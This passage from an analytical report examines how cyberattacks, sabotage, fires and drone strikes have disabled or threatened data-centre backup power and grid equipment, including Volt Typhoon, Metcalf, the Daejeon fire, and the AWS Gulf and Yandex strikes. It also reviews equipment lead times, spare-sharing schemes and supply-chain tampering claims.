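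Claroty had announced research in which its own staff got into the equipment, but some press coverage reported these flaws as attacks. SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* correctly presented disruption as a possibility. Eight days after Claroty's announcement, however, TechRadar published *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* (Udinmwen, 2026), with a summary that began "Hackers are breaking into cooling and backup power systems inside data centers".

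There is one claim of an actual large-scale intrusion. In April 2026, according to Claroty, the threat intelligence company Vecert reported that the Russian hacktivist group Killnet had attacked a French data centre and a supplier of backup power equipment. Killnet claimed access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks and published images that appear to show monitoring screens.

Claroty treats this as a significant breach, but the number comes from the attackers, who gain publicity by exaggerating. Attackers who can see a UPS's status also can't necessarily switch it off. Neither the group's claim nor Claroty's account includes an outage.

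### Access gained before a conflict

A state that wanted to disable power systems in a war would have good reason to break in years earlier and wait. American officials believe that China has done this. In May 2023, Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of infrastructure operators in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024, American agencies and their partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom reported that the group had entered organisations in energy, communications, transport and water, and had in some cases kept its access for at least five years.

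The agencies' claim that the intruders were inside these networks is well supported, since investigators found traces of them in the victims' systems. One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the security company Dragos reported that the intruders had stayed for more than 300 days and taken information about the layout of the grid. Their purpose is less certain, though the American agencies judged "with high confidence" that the group was preparing to move from office networks into operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, to disrupt it in a crisis.

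They inferred this from the group's choice of victims and from behaviour that did not fit ordinary spying. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has published an order or plan that would confirm it. China denies involvement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a private meeting in December 2024, and that the Americans present took this as an admission. The report strengthens the attribution somewhat, though it relies on the Americans' impressions of what was said.

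In August 2026, US authorities disrupted a hacking operation that had targeted the Department of Energy and power companies for years, according to court records cited in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). The accusation that China backed the operation again comes from the US.

None of this concerns a data centre's own generators or batteries, but it matters to data centres for two reasons. An attack on the grid would put many of them on backup power at once, and all of them would soon need diesel. The intrusions also show that well-resourced attackers like the one described earlier exist. A group that can stay undetected inside a utility for most of a year has time to find out which equipment shares a weakness.

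### The British generator

The newest case involves a generator closer in size to one a data centre might own. On 22 August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers affiliated with Iran had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. The government confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) quotes the energy minister, Michael Shanks, who called the generator "tiny" and said that "nobody lost power".

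The attribution to Iran is much weaker than the attribution of the Ukrainian attack to Russia. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026) states that the government has not formally blamed Iran or anyone else. Several newspapers repeated the Iranian link, but SecurityWeek notes that they relied largely on the Telegraph's account, so they add little independent confirmation. Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* attributes the link to the newspapers. The link may well be real, but for now it depends on unnamed sources.

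Officials have not identified the plant or explained how the attackers got in. The Financial Times described it as a peaker, a plant that runs for a few hours when demand is high or the wind is low. Many British peakers burn gas, as some data centres' generators do. But a peaker is built to sell power to the grid, and its owner may run it remotely, so its controls could be easier to reach than a standby generator's.

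It is also unclear whether the attackers kept the plant from running for all four days, or the owner kept it off while checking that they had gone. In *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Zorz (2026) that four days could be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. A data centre's UPS batteries would run out long before then.

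Attackers have targeted small generators elsewhere. NESO cites an attack in Poland in December 2025 that aimed to disrupt the energy system through distributed energy resources, the many small power sources connected to a grid.

Around the time of the British shutdown, attackers also disrupted water systems in 12 American states, including more than 30 systems in Minnesota. The Next Web reports that federal agencies blamed Iran for these attacks, and that most or all of them involved industrial controllers connected to the internet. Nobody has officially linked them to the British case, but they illustrate a common cause: dozens of separately owned sites were vulnerable because they had connected the same kind of equipment in the same way.

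Federal agencies warned in August that attackers were using AI-written programs to break into one common make of controller, including at energy sites. If AI shortens attackers' preparation, it also weakens the case for buying different designs. In the earlier example, buying four different designs instead of four identical units added 300 days to the attacker's work. If preparing for each design took 10 days instead of 100, the attacker would need 30 days for the identical units and 60 for the different ones, so the different designs would add only 30 days.

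### Has it happened to a data centre?

There is no public case of hackers taking a commercial data centre offline through its backup power. The closest case is in Ukraine, where the attackers may have cut power to computer rooms through the backup system, if E-ISAC is right that the UPS units served "data centers/closets". Those rooms belonged to electricity companies whose grid supply the attackers also controlled, and they were presumably far smaller and less well protected than a modern data centre with duplicate UPS sets and its own generators.

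The lack of a known case suggests that such attacks are rare, or at least rarely succeed. A long outage at a large cloud provider would be impossible to hide, and thousands of data centres have operated for decades with imperfectly protected equipment. Criminals also have little reason to attack backup power, since they can usually make more money by stealing data or locking it up for ransom.

But the lack of publicly known attacks is weaker evidence about states, because a state that had gained access to a data centre's power equipment would probably save that access for a crisis, as the American agencies believe Volt Typhoon is doing. Smaller incidents may also stay secret. The British shutdown became public only after about a month, when a newspaper reported it. According to a government source quoted by the Telegraph, the plant was well below the size at which operators must report cyber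 incidents.

An operator might not recognise an attack. UPS failures are common, and someone who finds a failed unit will look for a bad battery or a wrong setting before suspecting a foreign government, which is usually the right order. E-ISAC's analysts were sceptical about the Ukraine attack at first, because industrial companies often blame hackers for ordinary faults. They changed their minds because of malware samples and witnesses, though they still had no recordings of network traffic during the attack and no logs from the equipment in the field. A data centre that keeps no such records for its UPS units could mistake a small attack for a breakdown.

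## What happened when gunfire, fire and drones struck sites with redundant power?

Fire and drones have already stopped several large data centres, including their spare equipment. Physical damage is easier to study than an intrusion because operators have to tell their customers when to expect the service back. The table compares an accidental fire in Daejeon with three attacks.

| Event | What failed | What held | Recovery |
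|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf substation, California, April 2013 | More than half of the substation's transformers | The rest of the grid | 27 days |
| Government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, September 2025 | 384 UPS batteries and 96 computer systems, then the whole site | Copies of most of the data | 95 days |
| Amazon's cloud in the UAE and Bahrain, from March 2026 | Two zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, later more | Amazon's regions elsewhere | Incomplete after eight months |
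| Yandex data centres, Russia, October 2026 | Two sites and part of another | The company's other sites, with reduced service | No date announced by mid-October |

### Metcalf: the spares were somewhere else

The Metcalf substation, south of San Jose, belongs to the utility PG&E and helps supply Silicon Valley. In the early hours of 16 April 2013, one or more people shot at it for about 20 minutes. They also cut communication cables nearby, and mobile phone service went down, according to the American radio programme Marketplace (2023). Police arrived 21 minutes after the first emergency call.

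In CPUC's *PG&E Metcalf Incident* (2014), PG&E told the state regulator that 13 transformers and four circuit breakers were damaged and that restoration cost $15.4 million. Most press accounts, including the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on electric grid raises alarm* (2014), give 17 transformers. Reporters may have counted the four breakers as transformers, though that is a guess. According to Mic's *There Was a Potential Terrorist Attack in California in 2013*, the substation had 23 transformers, so the attackers damaged more than half of them on either count.

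Even several spare transformers would not have made up for that. Yet none of PG&E's customers lost power, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. A transmission grid has several routes between power stations and the places that use the power. When a substation drops out, operators can send current around it, as long as the remaining lines and power stations have spare capacity. They had plenty at that hour because demand was very low. The repairs took 27 days, during which the grid must have had less margin for a further loss.

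Redundancy worked at Metcalf because the rest of the grid, which the attackers did not touch, could make up for the damage. To black out the area, they would have had to disable other sites as well or attack when demand was heavy. Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired the federal energy regulator at the time, called the attack terrorism and thought it could have been disastrous in slightly different circumstances. The FBI did not consider it terrorism.

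That disagreement affects how reassuring the case is. If the attackers wanted a blackout, the grid withstood a serious attempt to cause one. If they only wanted to damage the substation, they succeeded, and the grid has still not faced an attacker of that kind who was trying to cause a blackout. The attack also didn't test Silicon Valley's data centres, because it never cut their supply.

Crews finished the work in 27 days because much of the equipment could be repaired. A site that has to order new transformers waits far longer.

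### Daejeon: the backup started the fire

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs the South Korean government's computers at three sites, in Daejeon, Gwangju and Daegu. In September 2025 the Daejeon site had ageing lithium-ion UPS batteries on the same floor as its servers. Contractors were moving the batteries to the basement as a precaution, according to Talib's (2025) Uptime Institute analysis, *South Korea data center fire sparks a stark reminder*. On the evening of 26 September one caught fire.

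A lithium-ion battery that overheats can go into thermal runaway, in which the heat drives chemical reactions that release more heat. The battery then heats neighbouring batteries until they also go into thermal runaway. The fire at Daejeon spread through 384 batteries and burned for about 22 hours, as The Asia Business Daily's *436 Public Services Halted"… NIRS Fire Extinguished After 22 Hours* reported. One worker suffered minor burns. TechRadar's *Hundreds of South Korean government services go offline following data center fire* reported a temperature of 160°C inside.

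The fire destroyed 96 of the site's computer systems. Staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. The shutdown accounted for about 85% of the affected systems and was almost certainly the right decision. The government's main online portal, the online postal services and the emergency call system went offline.

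Here the fault was in the UPS. A second set of batteries in the same room would have protected the servers against a worn-out battery, but it would have doubled the fuel for the fire that evening. Sagan's argument that a spare can do harm was about guards, but it fits this case fairly well.

Published counts of the damage differ, mostly because they count different things:

- **647 or 709 systems.** Officials first reported 647 systems at the site and later used a total of 709. Both numbers describe the same outage.
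- **436 services.** This early number covers only services for the public, and leaves out the systems that civil servants use internally.
- **96 systems.** These are the ones that the fire itself destroyed, out of the original 647.
- **234 to 400 batteries.** Early press estimates fell in this range. The official number is 384.

#### Data without a second copy

Only one of the 96 destroyed systems had no backup of its data, according to the battery trade publication BEST Magazine. That was G-Drive, an online storage service where each government official could keep up to 30 gigabytes of documents. Officials who had kept their work only there lost it.

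The government had the data for the other systems but often had no servers to run them on. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported figures from a member of parliament showing that only 28 of the 647 systems, or 4.3%, had standby disaster servers. The article also questioned an official claim that staff backed up more than 60% of the systems every day. Even systems with backups might have lost some recent work.

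NIRS had two other data centres, in Gwangju and Daegu, but they mostly ran their own systems, so NIRS had less redundancy than its three sites suggested. An AI company would be in the same position if it stored checkpoints in another city but owned no spare processors there.

#### A slow return

By the morning of 28 September, less than two days after the fire began, workers had removed the burnt batteries and restored the cooling, and more than half of the network equipment was running again, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*.

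Restoring the systems took much longer. Half of them were back after 21 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. About 355 of the 709 systems were still down at that point, though the fire had destroyed only 96. The other 250 or so were probably down because they depended on equipment or other systems that had burned.

The government restored the most essential services first, but slowly. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* reported that when 63.5% of all systems were working again, eight of the 40 in the top grade were still down. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reported that the last systems came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire, with the final three running from a cloud service at the Daegu centre.

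The fire shows that one failing battery can stop an entire data centre for months if the batteries, the servers and the only working copies of the services share a building. Police treated the fire as a case of professional negligence and booked five people. Nobody attacked the site, so the fire is not evidence of what attackers can or want to do.

### The Gulf: separate zones that failed within a day

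Amazon's cloud division opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the UAE in 2022. The UAE region has three availability zones, which Amazon numbers 1, 2 and 3. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had struck Iran, Iranian drones damaged data centres in both regions. The best timeline comes from the notices that AWS (2026) posted for its customers. (The times below are in UTC, four hours behind the UAE.)

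At about 12:30 on 1 March, objects hit a data centre in zone 2 and started a fire. In its first notices, Amazon reported only a "localized power issue". At 17:41 it said that firefighters had shut off the building's power supply and its generators, and that staff were still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

More generators could not have prevented this failure. Firefighters generally want the electricity off before they put water on burning equipment, and a generator that keeps the building live adds to the danger. The generators may have been working perfectly. At Daejeon too, people switched off working equipment because of a fire nearby. Reliability calculations like those earlier in this report include equipment breakdowns, but not cases in which someone has a good reason to shut down all the working machines at once.

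The region coped fairly well with the loss of zone 2. S3, the storage service that many other Amazon services depend on, kept operating normally. Amazon said that customers who ran copies of their applications in several zones stayed online. But several networking functions failed across the region for hours, and customers rushing to move to zones 1 and 3 had to wait longer for machines or accept a different type.

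At 05:59 on 2 March, about 17 hours after its first notice, Amazon reported new trouble in the UAE, which turned out to be a power failure in zone 3. It had posted its first notice about Bahrain three minutes earlier. These are the times of Amazon's posts rather than of the drone strikes, but they are close enough to suggest that the strikes were part of one wave.

Amazon had designed S3 to survive the complete loss of one zone, and with two down it began to fail at high rates. Machines already running in zone 1 generally kept going, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region, and the website they used to manage their systems stopped working properly.

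Amazon did not tell the news site 404 Media whether an Iranian attack had caused the outage. On 3 March it acknowledged that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) noted that this was the company's first such statement. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and gave Amazon's support for the American military as the reason, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), so a state had targeted the company deliberately.

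#### Why separate zones failed together

The distance between the zones kept the fire in zone 2 from spreading to zone 3. Zone 3 failed because a drone hit it as well.

Distance between zones gives much less protection against an attacker who can reach all of them. A drone that can disable one data centre can probably disable another of similar construction, so c, the earlier section's term for the chance that one method works on all of the units, was close to 1. The attacker had to disable only two zones because of how Amazon had designed S3. That required a second drone to get through, and the attacker had most of a day to send it.

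A cloud region's software runs partly as a single system, with storage, databases and controls spread across all of its zones. This lets the region survive the loss of one zone without customers noticing. Because of this shared design, the loss of two zones also severely disrupted services in zone 1, where Amazon reported no physical damage in March.

Amazon took a similar view of Bahrain, writing in September that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (AZ means availability zone). That description also fits an N+1 design that has lost two units, one more than it can spare.

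#### From hours to months

Amazon's estimates for the UAE region grew worse with nearly every important update:

| Date in 2026 | Amazon's message to customers in the UAE |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery is several hours away |
| 2 March | Recovery will take at least a day |
| 30 April | Restoring normal operations will take several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in zone 2 is beyond recovery, and work continues on zones 1 and 3 |
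| Mid-November | The region is still listed as disrupted |

The early estimates were probably honest. Staff could not inspect a burning building, and they first treated the event as a power cut, which usually ends within hours. They then found structural damage and water damage from the firefighting. The first notices made it reasonable to wait for the power to return on 1 March, but customers who did so lost time they could have used to move data out.

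By September Amazon listed zone 1 among the affected zones, although that zone had been operating normally in early March. Amazon did not explain the change in its public notices. From 3 March it sent most updates directly to affected customers, and it posted nothing more publicly about the region until 30 April. One of those customers, the database company MongoDB, still reported two badly impaired zones on 1 April in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), and it urged its own clients to move instead of waiting.

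Bahrain fared worse. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) covered reports of a second disruption there in late March. Amazon dates the loss of a second zone to April, after which the whole region became unavailable. In September, Amazon said it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain and promised an update in early 2027. Neither region had returned to full service by mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike.

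Zone 2 probably lost storage equipment to the strike, the fire or the water, as well as losing power. An operator that has lost only electricity can bring in generators and read the disks, but Amazon still could not recover the zone's data after six months. Amazon has not published an account of which equipment failed. The Gulf strikes are good evidence that a state can defeat redundancy between buildings, but weaker evidence about the generators and batteries inside them.

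#### What the distant copies saved

According to Amazon, most customers had re-established operations in other regions by September, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. They often had to act quickly. In the UAE, only 17 hours passed between the first notice and the trouble in zone 3. In Bahrain, Amazon began urging customers to copy their data elsewhere when the first zone failed, and they had until April to do it.

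Engineers made up some of the lost time by changing S3's software so that it could run on what remained of the region. By 3 March, customers could store new files in the UAE and read them back, but reading older files still depended on the damaged buildings. The change provided redundancy that nobody had installed in advance, and it helped customers get their data out while the repairs stalled.

A distant copy also needs computing capacity in another region. Amazon suggested regions in the United States, Europe and Asia, and it could absorb the load because the Gulf regions were a small part of its business. Moving a large AI service would be harder. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity for inference is. Amazon listed Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to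 build them, among the services disrupted in both regions.

*The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes the long outage as a test of Gulf governments' multibillion-dollar plans to attract far larger AI data centres.

### Yandex: three sites in four days

In October 2026, drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. One was at Sasovo, one in the Kaluga region and one near the city of Vladimir. The sites are spread around Moscow, roughly 200 kilometres or more from one another. Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on similar targets (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*).

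The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reported that on the night of 7 to 8 October, drones struck a machine-tool plant in Sasovo that houses a Yandex data centre. Attacks on two more Yandex sites in the next three days make it hard to believe that the drones were aimed at the plant itself.

The Sasovo site stopped completely. Yandex moved work to its other sites and reported that they were operating normally, but warned that customers might not be able to create new cloud resources. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured the company's connectivity at about 70% of its usual level (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). Users had trouble with online documents and file storage, and several unrelated Russian websites went offline because they ran on Yandex's cloud.

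A company with several sites should expect roughly that much disruption after losing one, but not a collapse. In the strikes that followed, several modules of the Kaluga data centre were "completely disabled", Yandex told Meduza (*Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026). The Vladimir site went fully offline on 11 October, along with dozens of cloud services, according to NV's *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (2026).

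Antoniuk counted five Yandex data centres in Russia. As an invented example, suppose all five were the same size and each ran at 80% of its capacity. If Yandex lost one, the other four could carry all the work by running at full capacity. If it lost two and part of a third, it would have between 40% and 60% of its original capacity for a load of 80%, and would have to switch off at least a quarter of its work. Any work that had moved from Sasovo to Kaluga or Vladimir would have had to move again.

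Yandex's three data centres were hundreds of kilometres apart, so a storm or grid fault was unlikely to disable them all in the same week, but all three were within range of Ukrainian drones. Amazon's customers did better with copies in Europe or America, which were outside the war. A company that has to keep its data and computers in one country may not have that option.

It is uncertain how long the damage will last. On 9 October, Yandex was still assessing it and said it was "very difficult" to say when the equipment would be running again. *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services* (Ofonagoro, 2026) still described services as disrupted on 14 October. Early estimates in the Gulf were too optimistic, so an early estimate from Yandex might have been too.

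Because of Sasovo, this is also the closest known case to an attack on an AI training site. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's supercomputers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Yandex had only three for training its language model, YandexGPT, according to Kanchwala's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (2026). The company could move its customers' cloud work to other buildings within a day, but it had nowhere to send the work of two supercomputers. With Sasovo down, two of the three supercomputers that trained YandexGPT had stopped.

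## How long could an attack keep a data centre offline?

How long an outage lasts depends on the fastest remaining way to restore power, which can matter more than the amount of damage. PG&E finished repairs at Metcalf in 27 days, while Amazon's Gulf regions were still disrupted after eight months.

An operator that has lost a transformer, for example, has up to five options: repair it, bypass it by feeding the load through another transformer with spare capacity, install a stored spare, borrow or rent a substitute, or, if none of those works, order a new one and wait. Crews can pursue several options at once, so the delay is the time the fastest one takes.

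If an attack breaks several kinds of equipment, the site stays offline until staff finish the slowest repair or workaround. Suppose a site loses its grid transformer and its main switchboard. Rented generators can stand in for the transformer after a week, but the switchboard has no bypass and a new one takes 44 weeks. The outage would therefore last 44 weeks, even if the site had a spare transformer.

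Renting generators also gets harder as sites grow. Four 2.5 MW generators would power the 10 MW hall from the earlier examples. A 100 MW site would need forty, along with fuel, cables and switchgear, and other businesses without power might be trying to rent the same machines.

### What a spare is worth

Suppose an attack destroys the one large transformer a site depends on. A new one takes 128 weeks to arrive, and installing and testing any replacement takes a week (an invented number). Transporting a spare stored elsewhere takes several days to about two weeks, according to PJM's *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces*, if the owner has planned the route or can get permits quickly. This example uses two weeks.

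We assume that a breakdown has a 1% chance of also ruining a spare kept beside the original, for instance through a fire, and that an attack has a 50% chance of doing so. We also assume that neither damages a spare stored elsewhere.

| Spare | Average outage after a breakdown | Average outage after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the original | 2.3 weeks | 65 weeks |
| Stored elsewhere | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
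| None | 129 weeks | 129 weeks |

A nearby spare is slightly better than a distant one after a breakdown but far worse after an attack. It saves two weeks of transport but risks a wait of 128 weeks if both transformers are lost, so the distant spare is better once the chance of that exceeds 2/128, or about 1.6%. The 65 weeks is an average of two equally likely outcomes, in which the site is either back in a week or down for nearly two and a half years.

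A state might also find the warehouse that holds the distant spare. If it had a 10% chance of destroying the spare, the average outage would rise from 3 weeks to nearly 16. One spare replaces only one transformer, so a site that has lost two and needs both would still have to wait for a second replacement.

### Waiting for a new one

Equipment's lead time is the time between ordering and receiving it. The research company Wood Mackenzie publishes the most widely quoted averages for the United States. The first three rows below come from its 2025 research, as given by Power Magazine and in its own *Making the connection* (2025). The last two come from Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, which is a law firm's guide and a weaker source.

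| Equipment | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks |
| Generator step-up transformer, which raises a power station's output to grid voltage | 144 weeks |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks |
| Piston-engine generator | 1 to 3 years |
| Large turbine | 2 to 4 years |

Foley & Lardner compare the piston engines with turbines for generating power, so the wait for a standby diesel generator may be different.

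Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* shows the average wait for a transformer rising from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024. There is little sign of a large improvement in 2026. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* still gives an average of about 128 weeks and three to five years for the biggest units, though the average may repeat the 2025 survey. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reported in November that an order can take more than three years.

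Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives the most optimistic estimate, with lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Those are minimums, so they don't necessarily contradict the longer averages. Rystad also expects factories to add a lot of capacity in 2026, with the United States adding the most. But Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, expects the American shortage to last through 2030.

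Smaller transformers are easier to find. The units that serve a single data hall are more like the distribution transformers that utilities buy in bulk. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* cites an estimate that between 1.4 and 2.4 million distribution transformers are added or replaced in the United States each year. Many are far too small for a data hall, and waits for some types have grown, but a buyer may find a suitable one that has already been built.

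The owner of a wrecked AI site might get a replacement transformer sooner than the lead time, which is how long an ordinary customer waits after joining the queue. Yury Dvorkin, who studied the transformer shortage at Johns Hopkins University, expects transformers to go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium" (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*).

If an AI company's $2 billion site loses its value evenly over five years, every idle day costs the company about $1.1 million. Paying several million dollars extra for another customer's transformer would be worthwhile if it brought the site back a week sooner.

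The transformer would still have to fit, and Gordon notes that each utility orders equipment to its own specifications. A company building several data centres to the same design has the better option of taking the part from an unfinished site.

### Can data centres borrow from utilities?

American utilities share spare transformers. The Edison Electric Institute is the trade association for investor-owned utilities, and its *Spare Equipment and Grid Resilience Programs* states that individual companies own hundreds of spares and describes several ways of sharing them.

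The Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) is the most binding of the transformer-sharing programmes. Members commit spares and must sell them to a member in need, but only after a terrorist attack has disabled a substation and the president has declared a state of emergency. The buyer must also have committed at least one spare of the same class, according to a filing by the New York utilities NYSEG and RG&E with their state regulator. SpareConnect only puts companies in touch with one another and leaves them to agree on terms.

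Grid Assurance keeps a stock of equipment for subscribers. According to the trade publication Electrical Marketing, subscribers can draw on it after physical attacks, cyberattacks, earthquakes and severe weather, and the company expects to help transport it. *Strategic Transformer Reserves*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also covers mobile substations, which carry a transformer and switchgear on a trailer. A mobile substation might restore part of a large site's supply while crews work on the rest.

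Utilities set up these schemes for the grid, so a data centre's access depends largely on who owns the broken equipment. If the local utility owns the transformer, it can request a spare through the scheme, but it may have to reconnect hospitals and homes first. If the data-centre company owns the transformer, the company would have to join a scheme, and it could buy through STEP only if it had already committed a spare of its own. STEP covers only transformers, so it would not help a site that had lost its UPS units or generators.

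Gordon thinks a useful government stockpile would be very difficult to create because the products are so specialised. He would rather help smaller utilities join the existing schemes.

### The Gladstone estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from their company, Gladstone AI. They wrote that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion AI data centre out of service for more than six months.

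The report gives a first-hand account of a November 2024 tour of a data centre that housed AI computers for a large cloud company. Former special forces operators and intelligence professionals joined the tour. One of the operators thought that a strike that could destroy a key component would cost less than $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. Elsewhere, the report puts the budget at under $30,000. When asked how long it would take to get the facility back online, the site's security lead replied, "A year? Six months at least."

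Harris and Harris do not name the site or the operators. Their sources asked them to withhold details of the method, and the published version redacts those details and part of the security lead's answer. This was responsible, but it prevents outside engineers from checking the estimate. One operator also told them that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack, so the estimate applies to a site without those additions.

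The price is the less convincing part of the claim, because it seems to cover only the strike and not the months of study, the people, the travel or the failed attempts. But a state could easily pay a hundred times as much, so the price matters mainly for judging whether smaller groups could do the same.

Comparing $30,000 with $2 billion also exaggerates the imbalance, because the attack would not destroy the whole site. Under the five-year assumption used above, six idle months would cost the owner about $200 million. That is still more than 6,000 times the cost of the strike, or 67 times if the strike really cost $3 million.

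The six-month figure has more support. It is shorter than every lead time in the table above, so a site that had to order a new part with a normal lead time would be unlikely to be back online that soon. The Gulf strikes and the Daejeon fire also show that physical damage can shut down a large data centre for months, though both damaged much more than one component.

The main gap is that the published text does not discuss whether staff could repair the component, bypass it, rent a substitute or take one from another site. Someone in charge of security may not know all of those options. Repairs at Metcalf took less than a month, which also counts against the six-month estimate. Harris and Harris accept that special government authorities could considerably shorten the wait for key parts. Six months is therefore a reasonable guess for a site that has no spare and cannot repair or bypass the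 lost component, but a poor guess for sites in general.

Nobody has publicly tested the attack either, and the other evidence does little to resolve that doubt. Former special forces operators are better placed to judge what a small team could reach and destroy than how a duplicated electrical system would respond. The strikes on Amazon and Yandex show that a state can disable data centres by force, but they involved military drones in wartime, so they don't show whether an undisclosed method with a budget of $30,000 would work.

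Attackers would also risk being caught. A team sent into the United States might be discovered before it acted, and an attack traced to a foreign government could start a war. Harris and Harris think perfect security is impossible and want sites to be secure enough that any successful attack could be traced, which would make the threat of retaliation credible.

Fear of retaliation did not stop Iran and Ukraine from attacking data centres, but both were already at war. It probably protects American sites fairly well in peacetime, and much less once a war has begun.

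### Equipment from China

A war with China could make an attack more likely and delay replacement parts. Harris and Harris warn that China makes many of a data centre's critical components, including transformers, generators and UPS units, and could hold back deliveries or tamper with the equipment before shipping it. The public evidence is much better for the risk of withheld deliveries than for the risk of tampering.

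Gordon reports that the US imports most of its finished transformers, though from many countries. Mabee's *Chinese Transformer Complaint Filed with U.S. Government* quotes an Energy Department counterintelligence official who said in 2019 that more than 200 Chinese transformers had entered the American energy sector in ten years, and none before then.

The Johns Hopkins study that Tuddenham describes estimates that the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high. The gap would grow to about 25% if a trade disruption also cut materials from unstable trading partners by up to 70%.

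Harris and Harris go further and predict that China will quietly divert equipment to its own AI projects. They expect the delays to look like ordinary shortages, which makes the prediction hard to test. Waits for equipment are long now, but rising demand is enough to explain them.

The evidence of tampering is weaker. Harris and Harris write that back-door electronics, hidden parts that give an outsider access, "are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers". They link to a story by the Christian broadcaster CBN.

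In the best-documented case, federal authorities seized a large transformer made by the Chinese company Jiangsu Huapeng at the port of Houston in 2019 and took it to Sandia National Laboratories, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Transformer Technology's *U.S. seized a power transformer shipped from China* (2020). Officials would not comment. Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250 Ton Chinese Power Transformer* describes one industrial-security specialist's claim that a hidden back door in a Chinese transformer prompted a 2020 presidential order on grid equipment.

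Alrich (2020), who also writes about grid security, disputed that account. The specialist had written that a utility found the electronics when it tested the transformer on delivery, but the seized transformer never reached the utility. Alrich acknowledged that this alone does not rule out a back door. The seizure shows that officials were suspicious of the transformer, but not what they found.

Schneier's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* quotes a Reuters story in which two unnamed people described undocumented communication devices inside Chinese-made batteries and inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Some of the batteries reportedly contained cellular radios. Reuters could not find out how many units experts had examined, and the quoted account does not establish who put the devices there or why.

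Official warnings mostly describe what the equipment could allow. An American intelligence estimate, quoted in Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks*, judged that China's position as a leading supplier of transformers, circuit breakers and inverters creates "cyber vulnerability risks". The White House's August 2026 executive order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, states only that foreign equipment "might have" digital back doors. Officials may have secret evidence, so these warnings deserve some weight, but the warnings are not public findings of sabotage.

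The order's list of equipment includes substation transformers, backup generators and UPS units that support critical infrastructure. It targets suppliers with ties to 24 countries, mainly China (Martin, *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, 2026). The order bars no purchase until the Energy Department decides that the equipment poses a risk, and the department has until 24 December 2026 to publish its rules. The list refers to items used in grid substations, control rooms and power stations, so it is unclear how far the order applies to a data centre's own equipment. A separate ban on Chinese data-centre devices, which officials were drafting in August, concerns optical parts that carry data (China Economic Review, *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices*, 2026).

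A broad ban on foreign grid components could lengthen outages by shrinking the supply of replacements. Industry representatives say in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) that restrictions should depend on what a component can do, not where it comes from. Gordon similarly distinguishes parts that can communicate remotely from materials such as steel cores and copper windings.

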